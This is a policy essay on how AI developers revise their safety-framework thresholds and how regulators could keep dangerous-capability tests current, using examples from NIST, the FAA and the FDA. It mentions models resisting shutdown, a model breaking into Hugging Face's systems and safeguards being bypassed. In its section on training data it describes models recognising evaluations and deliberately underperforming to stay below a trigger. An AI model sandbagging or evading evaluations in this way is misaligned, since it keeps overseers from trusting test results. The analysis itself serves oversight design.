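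Google DeepMind updates its framework at least once a year, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Its April 2026 revision was the clearest tightening by any of the three companies that year. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that the new levels trigger a proportionate assessment before a risk becomes critical, and that the security standard now covers insider threats and well-resourced criminal or terrorist groups. A year earlier, Anthropic had narrowed its own standard's coverage of insider threats.

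No regulator or independent evaluator has to agree before any of the three companies changes a threshold. Anthropic commissions outside reviews of its risk reports, so some of the people who assess the evidence are separate from those who decide. But the reviewers assess the company's reasoning about risk and are not asked to approve new thresholds.

### The case against self-amendment

Critics argue that companies loosen their commitments as their models approach the risk thresholds, and cite OpenAI's 2025 revision as one example. In February of that year, OpenAI said its models were close to the High level for biology. Two months later, it changed its rules on release. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above medium risk, but would now release high-risk models with suitable safeguards and would consider releasing a critical-risk model if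 a rival had already released a similar one.

This change affected the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI could have released it only after judging that safeguards had reduced the risk to medium.

OpenAI also dropped persuasion from the risks it tracked, and said it would handle persuasion through its terms of service and by monitoring use. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found its reasons unconvincing. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework five months later. Advances in scientific knowledge do not easily explain both decisions, though the companies may simply disagree about how severe the harm could be.

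In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz makes the more serious charge that Anthropic's 2026 rewrite broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The rewrite replaced this commitment with plans for the company and more demanding recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. GovAI worries that other companies will cite the change when they weaken their own commitments.

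### The developers' defence

The companies reply that they wrote their early thresholds before anyone had much experience with dangerous models, and got some of them wrong. Anthropic's first policy named specific tests, and when the company replaced some placeholder tasks with what it considered a better test of autonomy, it found that the policy could be read as requiring a formal amendment first. The policy also called for a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in computing power, and Anthropic later admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to show such a margin.

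Anthropic therefore stopped specifying tests in version 2.0 of the policy. Instead, it had to argue that a model was far enough below a threshold, using the best evidence available at the time. The company explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. This is a sound reason, and it is also why US agencies put details in guidance. But Anthropic also dropped the sixfold margin, which left outsiders with no number to check.

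OpenAI's experience with Astra supports the companies' argument in a different way. The 2025 framework said little about what safeguards a Critical model would need. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had criticised this gap, though it was fairly favourable about the new structure overall. OpenAI had to fill in much of the detail in August 2026, when it already had such a model. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the whole framework, most of which dated from 2023.

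The threshold still had an effect. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release, and reports that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI also began monitoring all uses of Astra that involved tools, which it estimated took about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. The threshold was only one reason for these measures. Another was that a different unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

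Anthropic defends its 2026 rewrite mainly by pointing to competition. It argues that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This may be true, but it is an argument against acting alone and has little to do with badly written thresholds. Anthropic kept some commitments that depend on its rivals' progress. For example, if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained.

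### Anthropic's July 2026 revision as a test

Anthropic's revision of its AI research threshold on 8 July 2026 is a useful test of the two explanations, because the company published its reasons and METR later saw much of the private evidence. If the critics are right, Anthropic should have been close to the threshold when it made the revision, and the revision should have made the threshold harder to cross. If Anthropic is right, the revision should have corrected a fault in the definition.

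Before the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic's policy had two levels for AI research. The lower was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that this level was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out. Version 3.0 took effect two weeks later, and the current policy has no such level. A model now reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI contributes to a "dramatic acceleration" in progress.

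The second condition means doubling the rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two years at that rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so doubling the rate means making that gain in one year.

The July revision dealt with a case in which AI makes research much faster while other sources of progress slow down. Suppose spending on computers falls, so that progress without AI would drop from ninefold to threefold a year, and AI raises it back to ninefold. AI has doubled the pace, because two years of threefold progress also amount to ninefold, but overall progress is no faster than before. Under version 3.4 this does not meet the threshold, because the pace must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen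 without such help.

Anthropic has a reasonable case for this. It wants the threshold to detect when AI starts improving itself faster and faster, and a steady pace of progress is not good evidence of that. The earlier wording had this problem, and someone could have noticed it whether or not Anthropic's models were close to the threshold.

However, the timing supports the critics. The revision took effect one week before 15 July, the date covered by Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that the acceleration was less than twofold. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the central estimate in the private version was just below two and that Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied an acceleration of 1.97. In Anthropic's example, an acceleration of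 1.97 would produce a 76-fold gain in a year, compared with 81-fold at an acceleration of two, and that difference is far too small to measure reliably.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not.

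The critics' case is also stronger because Anthropic settled two ambiguities in about three months and both times made the threshold harder to reach. In April, it had clarified that the threshold referred to doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not doubling researchers' productivity. This was the harder reading to meet, since twice as much research does not necessarily produce twice as much progress.

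But soon after the revision, on 10 November, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, as the policy allows. This is compatible with its decision about Mythos 5.2, published a day earlier, which concerned only that model. If Anthropic had rewritten the definition only to avoid meeting it, it would have had little reason to count expected progress so soon afterwards. However, it also had a legal duty to tell investors about important risks, which may have influenced what it said in the filing.

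Outsiders can't fully check the decision either. Anthropic has not said which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and Zinner notes that METR could not publish the forecasts because Anthropic had redacted them.

The July revision looks like a genuine correction that also suited the company. It had much less effect than the February rewrite, which changed what happens after Anthropic crosses the threshold. The 2025 policy would have required the company to show that its safeguards were adequate before it continued training or deployment. Under the current policy, it plans to record and monitor all critical AI development work, carry out ambitious security research and publish its progress, but it does not have to stop while it does so. In the November filing, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications of having met the threshold.

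## Which mechanisms would work for frontier AI evaluation thresholds

At the recent rate of progress, an AI test that can measure four times the level of today's best model stays useful for about seven months. Most mechanisms in cryptography, aviation and medicine took years to replace a requirement, so few would work for AI without changes.

| Mechanism | Measured lag | Who makes the change | Notice to users | Products already approved | Cost of a needless change |
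|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End dates for algorithms | About 7 years for DES and Triple DES, almost 9 for SHA-1 signatures | NIST, without rulemaking | Under 2 years to 18 years | Old data stays readable; modules move to a historical list | Replacing software and hardware twice |
| Expiring module approvals | Over 7 years from announcing FIPS 140-3 to ending FIPS 140-2 | NIST | About 6 years | Valid for up to 5 years | Months of retesting |
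| Expiring web certificates | Almost 12 years for SHA-1 | Four browser makers | Up to almost 4 years | Valid until they expire, within 47 days from 2029 | Minutes, if automated |
| Core standard with supplements | 5 to 23 years from early use of a technique to its supplement, then 19 months to FAA recognition | A committee, then each regulator | No end date | Can keep the old edition | New tools and training at hundreds of companies |
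| Emergency directives | 30 days for the A320, over 4 months to ground the 737 MAX | FAA or EASA | About a day for the A320 | Must comply or stop flying | $255 of labour per A320, plus cancelled flights |
| Recognised standards | 5 to 9 months after a new edition, but about 15 years to write one for medical software | FDA, after a committee | None to about 5 years | Keep their clearance | Low, because use is voluntary |
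| Pre-approved change plans | None for the product; pass marks have no review date | Manufacturer within the plan, FDA outside it | Manufacturer decides | Pass marks stay as authorised | A new submission |

The lags are measured from different events, such as a published attack or a new edition of a standard, so they are only roughly comparable. The quickest change was to the A320, where a regulator could act alone and a replacement was ready. AI developers often have no harder test ready when models saturate the old one.

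### End dates and expiring approvals

NIST can set an end date years ahead when it can forecast how an algorithm will weaken. Forecasts for AI tests are much less reliable. Two plausible growth rates gave expiry dates more than four months apart for METR's old task suite. That is a large gap for a test that may last only seven months, so it makes more sense to retire a test when models reach a stated score. A calendar date could still be a backstop for tests that nobody has checked recently.

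Expiring approvals require a body that can refuse a product, and retesting has to be cheap. The United States has no such body for AI. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other partners. The order also bars interpreting this scheme as authority for mandatory licensing.

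Leading developers replace their models every few months, so a one-year approval would often outlast the model. An expiry date on the evaluation result would be more useful. A developer that tested a model in January could then no longer cite the result in July if it had since given the model better tools or more time to reason.

### Supplements, recognised tests and change plans

A core standard with supplements only works if experts accept the core, and AI evaluation experts don't yet agree on one. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark papers in which only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Experts might still agree on a short core about how to run and report a test. It could require developers to state the uncertainty in their results, disclose which tools the model had and test their most capable internal model. Separate supplements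 could then cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and other harms.

A recognised list depends on somebody finishing the standards. AI tests are easier to finish than medical software standards, because one institute can write a test without a committee's consensus. AISI built its hardest cyber test in under eight months. But manufacturers use FDA's list largely because it saves them work in a review they can't avoid. US developers of frontier AI face no such review, so a list of tests would need some other legal consequence.

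Pre-approved change plans need pass marks that stay up to date. A pass mark for a model's ability could be out of date within months, but one for its safeguards might last longer. A regulator could approve updates in advance, provided the safeguards still blocked a stated share of harmful requests and the model's ability stayed close to that of the first approved version. Without the comparison to that first version, eight updates that each increased the length of task the model can do by 10 percent would together more than double that length.

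### Emergency orders

Emergency directives depend on prompt incident reports, the power to withdraw a product and, ideally, a safe version to return to. The US government has shown that it can get an AI model withdrawn quickly. On 12 June 2026 it issued an export control directive against Anthropic's Fable 5, which effectively suspended access worldwide. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) reports that another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials who had not been involved in the earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had made the model safe.

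The A320 directive named the faulty software version and the remedy, but after the Fable 5 directive, other developers did not know what to change in their own models. *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* (Londoño, 2026) makes much the same complaint.

A bill before Congress would give such orders a clearer legal basis. It would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it.

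A developer that runs a model on its own servers can move users back to an earlier version, much as airlines went back to L103+. It can't do this once it has released a model's weights for anyone to download, so an emergency order would be far less effective against such a model.

### Thresholds that move with the frontier

Many proposals would let regulators update thresholds more easily. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends thresholds that are flexible and "readily updated", and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would give regulators the power to revise them quickly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a compute threshold that rises over time so that it covers only a few systems.

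A threshold set relative to the largest training run would do this automatically, although *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that it could cover anywhere from 6 to 35 models a year. The main objection is that a relative threshold depends on the size of other models, not on how dangerous a model is. A model that can help someone build a weapon does not become safer when a rival trains a larger one. Relative thresholds therefore seem useful for deciding which models to examine first, but not for deciding which safeguards a model needs.

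The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which also provides for emergency orders, sets an initial threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would review it at least every two years and could raise it by regulation, with at least 180 days' notice. If the computation needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, performance that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about an eighth as many in two years. The Under Secretary would have to consider such efficiency gains, which would often be a reason to lower the threshold, but the bill gives the Under Secretary no power to lower it.

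Regulators can also correct a poor threshold case by case. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests that technically knowledgeable regulators could grant rapid exemptions. Exemptions would only help with harmless models above the threshold, so dangerous models below it would need another remedy. Regulators also have to trust the compute figures that developers give them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on these figures and had no independent technical way to verify them.

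### Lists of tests kept by a public body

*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) proposes something close to NIST's list of algorithms. The EU's AI Office would regularly review the tests that developers use for dangerous abilities and publish a list of the ones developers should stop using. Grounds for retiring a test would include saturation, leaks into training data and high error rates. For each test on the list, the AI Office would give its reasons, a timetable and any alternatives, and developers could appeal. Companies selling models in the EU would then have to update their published test results.

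The paper uses "deprecate" for what NIST would call "disallow", and deliberately sets no numerical cut-offs. Its flexible criteria suit problems that need judgement, such as a badly designed task. But without a number, a developer and the AI Office could argue for months about whether a test was saturated.

Choosing a number is harder than it looks. Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the uncertainty in their scores:

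S = exp(−(gap / uncertainty)²)

S is close to 1 when the top models can't be reliably told apart. On a test with 400 questions, top scores of 95 and 92 percent give an S of about 0.86, which counts as high saturation. Scores of 4 and 2 percent give about 0.87. The researchers warn that such low scores do not mean that models have mastered the task, but S alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. On a rule-out test, the developer hopes for low scores, because they mean that every leading model has failed. A list of rule-out tests should therefore use the score itself as its trigger, rather than S.

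Whoever keeps the list should also define saturation in advance. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) counts a question as saturated when the three strongest reference models answer it correctly on the first attempt. Requiring eight models instead of three changed one weaker model's estimated science ability from 0.01 to −0.95 on the paper's scale.

US agencies have started to build their own tests. In July 2026, NIST announced a platform that grades models on data it keeps private (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The June executive order also calls for a classified cyber benchmark and has the director of NSA decide which models it covers. Tech Policy Press criticises the choice of an intelligence agency for this kind of role. The criticism is reasonable, because NSA has its own uses for models that find security flaws, and NIST's dependence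 on NSA contributed to the Dual_EC_DRBG affair.

### Scheduled reviews and safety cases

Scheduled reviews are already common, but most are too infrequent to keep tests current. The *FRONTIER Act* would require a yearly review of the rules for developers' safety frameworks. If the length of tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about tenfold between reviews. A yearly review is better suited to general rules, such as who must report and what a framework must contain. METR found that only nine of the developers' own policies specified how often they would run evaluations.

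A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2024 Carmen Cârlan, Francesca Gomez and colleagues proposed that developers keep updating these arguments after release, using methods borrowed from driverless cars. The developer links each claim to measurements, and if a measurement falls outside its agreed range, the argument may no longer hold. For example, a claim that safeguards stop most attacks might depend on testers needing at least 50 hours to get around them. If someone gets around them in five hours, the developer has to revise the argument.

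A safety case could be especially useful after a model has passed every rule-out test, when the developer has to show that its safeguards are adequate. But a safety case can contain many measurements and still leave out an important danger, and it needs a reviewer who can reject it.

### The argument over FDA-style approval

The strictest proposal would require a regulator's approval before a developer releases a model. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, a senior White House economic adviser, suggested that new models should be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The executive order signed the following month made its reviews voluntary.

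*Certified Safe* (2024) describes a full approval scheme based on the FAA's type certification. A developer would need permission before training a model above a compute threshold. During training, the regulator would write the requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to meet each one. Requirements written then would be more up to date than rules fixed years earlier. But the unsolved problems listed in the proposal include designing reliable experiments, writing a complete set of requirements, and dealing with companies that secretly use models internally.

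In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell made a more fundamental criticism, that simply copying approval regulation would work poorly for frontier AI because the product is hard to define, many actors help develop and deploy it, and some of its potential harms are unknown. They thought that better testing and experience with other kinds of regulation could overcome some of these problems.

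Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) accepts that AI models differ from drugs, since their behaviour depends on later training, who uses them and which systems they are connected to. It proposes starting with cybersecurity, where a model either exploits a flaw or doesn't. It also argues that a voluntary scheme can't bind a reckless developer, which is hard to dispute. Cyber tests seem the best place to start, though someone still has to judge whether success on a few systems means a model has crossed a threshold.

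Lyons (2026) argues in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* that mandatory vetting would do little for security and would harm innovation and competition. Londoño expects regulators to favour established companies and punish ones that politicians dislike. Even so, he considers the White House's informal process worse in some ways than an FDA-style one, because it has no public standard and little opportunity for appeal. The framework the executive order called for was ready by 1 August, but Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose its contents.

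Carpenter and Ezell's objection seems stronger than the general complaint about delay. A regulator could decide quickly if Congress gave it staff and a deadline, but its approval would mean little without tests that work.

The *FRONTIER Act* takes a middle course by licensing private verifiers to assess the largest developers. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence after finding that new technology had made its methods obsolete. Fathom, which supports independent verification, praises the bill for not fixing a single testing method in law. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, also prefers this approach to putting detailed technical standards in the statute. Sexton objects that the bill does not require anyone to decide whether a model should be blocked before its release. The bill also doesn't specify when a method becomes obsolete, so a verifier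 could keep using a weak test until an official intervened. The bill was still pending in a House committee in September 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

### An illustrative design

The following design is only an illustration, with invented numbers. It combines several of these mechanisms for one danger, cyberattacks.

A statute would define the harm, and could use the *FRONTIER Act*'s definition of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The statute would also require stronger safeguards for any new model above a compute threshold unless an accepted test has ruled out the dangerous ability.

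A technical body then decides what ability would make such an attack possible. In this example, it sets the capability threshold at attacks that would take a skilled person 640 hours, or 16 working weeks. It publishes a list of rule-out tests, each with one of NIST's labels:

- Acceptable means that a developer may cite a model's failure on the test as evidence that the model is below the threshold.
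- Deprecated means that a developer may still cite the test, but must accept some risk and publish additional evidence.
- Disallowed means that a developer may not use the test for a new model.
- Legacy use means that an old result still counts for a model released while the test was acceptable, until the developer changes the model or its tools.

The body deprecates a test when any developer's model, released or not, solves a third of the longest tasks, and disallows it three months later. On METR's curve with k = 1, a model that solves a third of these tasks has a time horizon of half their length. Models will reach the test's ceiling after one more doubling of the time horizon, which takes 3.6 months, so the body disallows the test just before then. If the curve is flatter, models reach the trigger earlier, which gives the body more time.

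In the next table, the best model starts at 40 hours. Test A can measure up to 160 hours and test B up to 640.

| Month | Best model's time horizon | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 hours | Acceptable | In preparation |
| 3.6 | 80 hours | Deprecated | In preparation |
| 6.6 | 143 hours | Disallowed | Must be ready |
| 10.8 | 320 hours | Disallowed | Deprecated |
| 13.8 | 570 hours | Disallowed | Disallowed |
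| 14.4 | 640 hours | Disallowed | Disallowed |

By month 13.8 no accepted tests are left, and every new model the law covers needs stronger safeguards. The best model reaches the threshold about two and a half weeks later. The body needs a quick way to exempt models that are obviously much weaker, but it doesn't need a harder test for this threshold.

The margin depends on the growth rate. If models started doubling every two and a half months, the best one would reach test A's ceiling about two weeks before the body disallowed the test. The body would therefore have to shorten the three-month period whenever progress sped up.

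The labels also have to change quickly. If the body met every three months and a model reached the trigger the day after a meeting, it would deprecate the test three months later and disallow it three months after that, well after models had passed the ceiling. Developers should instead report scores within two weeks, and the label should change automatically.

The EU's procedure for amending its compute threshold would be too slow for updating the tests, because it would probably take about six months of test A's seven-month life. It could still work for updating the definition of the dangerous ability, which should change less often than the tests.

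The body could disallow a test immediately if somebody leaked it or found a serious flaw in it. It would have to reply publicly to any credible published warning within 30 days, a duty NIST did not have in 2007. A separate official would decide whether to restrict a model, using orders that expire, like those in the *FRONTIER Act*.

### Capture by developers

San Joaquin and colleagues point out that AI companies have little reason to retire tests that make their models look good. With a rule-out test, a developer benefits when its model fails, so developers that had captured the body would push for tests that were too hard or had little to do with the real danger. They might also persuade it to set the threshold at 640 hours when an attacker needed only 100 hours of skilled work. The score trigger would not reveal either problem, because models would keep failing.

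The body could try each test on human experts first to guard against irrelevant or impossible tests. If people who could carry out the attack can't pass the test, a model's failure shows very little. The body should also run some tests itself with good tools, since a developer could get a low score by giving its model poor tools. It would also need access to unreleased models, because a developer could otherwise delay the trigger by not testing its best model.

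Who pays the verifiers also matters. Sexton warns that private verifiers paid by the companies they audit could become rubber stamps. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the *FRONTIER Act*. OpenAI's support does not show that the law is weak, but if developers can choose their verifiers, verifiers will be tempted to offer lenient audits to win business. The technical body could assign a verifier to each developer and collect the fee itself. This would not protect the choice of threshold from developers, who would probably have the most influence there because they know the most about their models.

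### Tests in the training data

Leaked answers usually make a model look more capable than it is. In a rule-out test, that leads to safeguards the model may not need, which is wasteful but not dangerous. It is more dangerous if a model recognises a leaked test and deliberately does badly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that models are increasingly likely to identify evaluations and behave differently in them. If a model could solve 40 percent of the longest tasks but recognised 30 percent of them and failed those on purpose, it would score 28 percent, below the one-third trigger.

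The body could keep its tasks secret and replace a fifth of them each time it uses the test. If a model does much better on the old tasks than on equally hard new ones, the old ones have probably leaked. If it does much worse, it might be recognising them and deliberately underperforming. This comparison would miss a model that underperforms equally on both.

Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that private tests saturate more slowly than public ones, but only four of their 60 tests were private. Secrecy can make a test harder to recognise even if it does not make the test last longer. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the test, so the body should publish each test after disallowing it.

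### A body too small to keep up

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the government, has a budget of $15 million. Sexton argues for at least $100 million a year. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* also describes the centre as under-resourced and its funding as precarious.

The cost of timing skilled people gives a rough estimate of the budget this design would need. A test with 20 tasks is too small, because a score of one-third would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. With 50 tasks, the margin is about 13 points. If three people attempt each of 50 tasks, test A takes 24,000 hours of work and test B takes 96,000. At $100 an hour, the two tests cost $12 million. Similar tests for two other dangers would bring the total to $36 million over about 14 months, excluding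 staff and computing. CAISI's present budget would not cover this, but $100 million a year probably would.

Money can't remove all the delay. A person working full time needs 16 weeks to finish a 640-hour task, and test B has to be ready in about 28 weeks, which leaves 12 weeks to write and check the tasks. For cyberattack tests, the body could save time by using recently discovered flaws in real software. Biological tests would be harder to speed up, because they may need laboratory work or experts to judge the results.

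If test B is late, the body has no accepted test after it disallows test A, and developers have to add stronger safeguards. At present, a developer can call the result of a saturated test inconclusive and continue without them. This design would give developers a reason to help create harder tests, although some would have to add safeguards to harmless models because a public agency was behind schedule. The body could let developers submit their own tests and promise a decision within 60 days, as FDA must when someone asks it to recognise a standard. But a small body under that deadline would find it harder to notice a test designed for models to fail.
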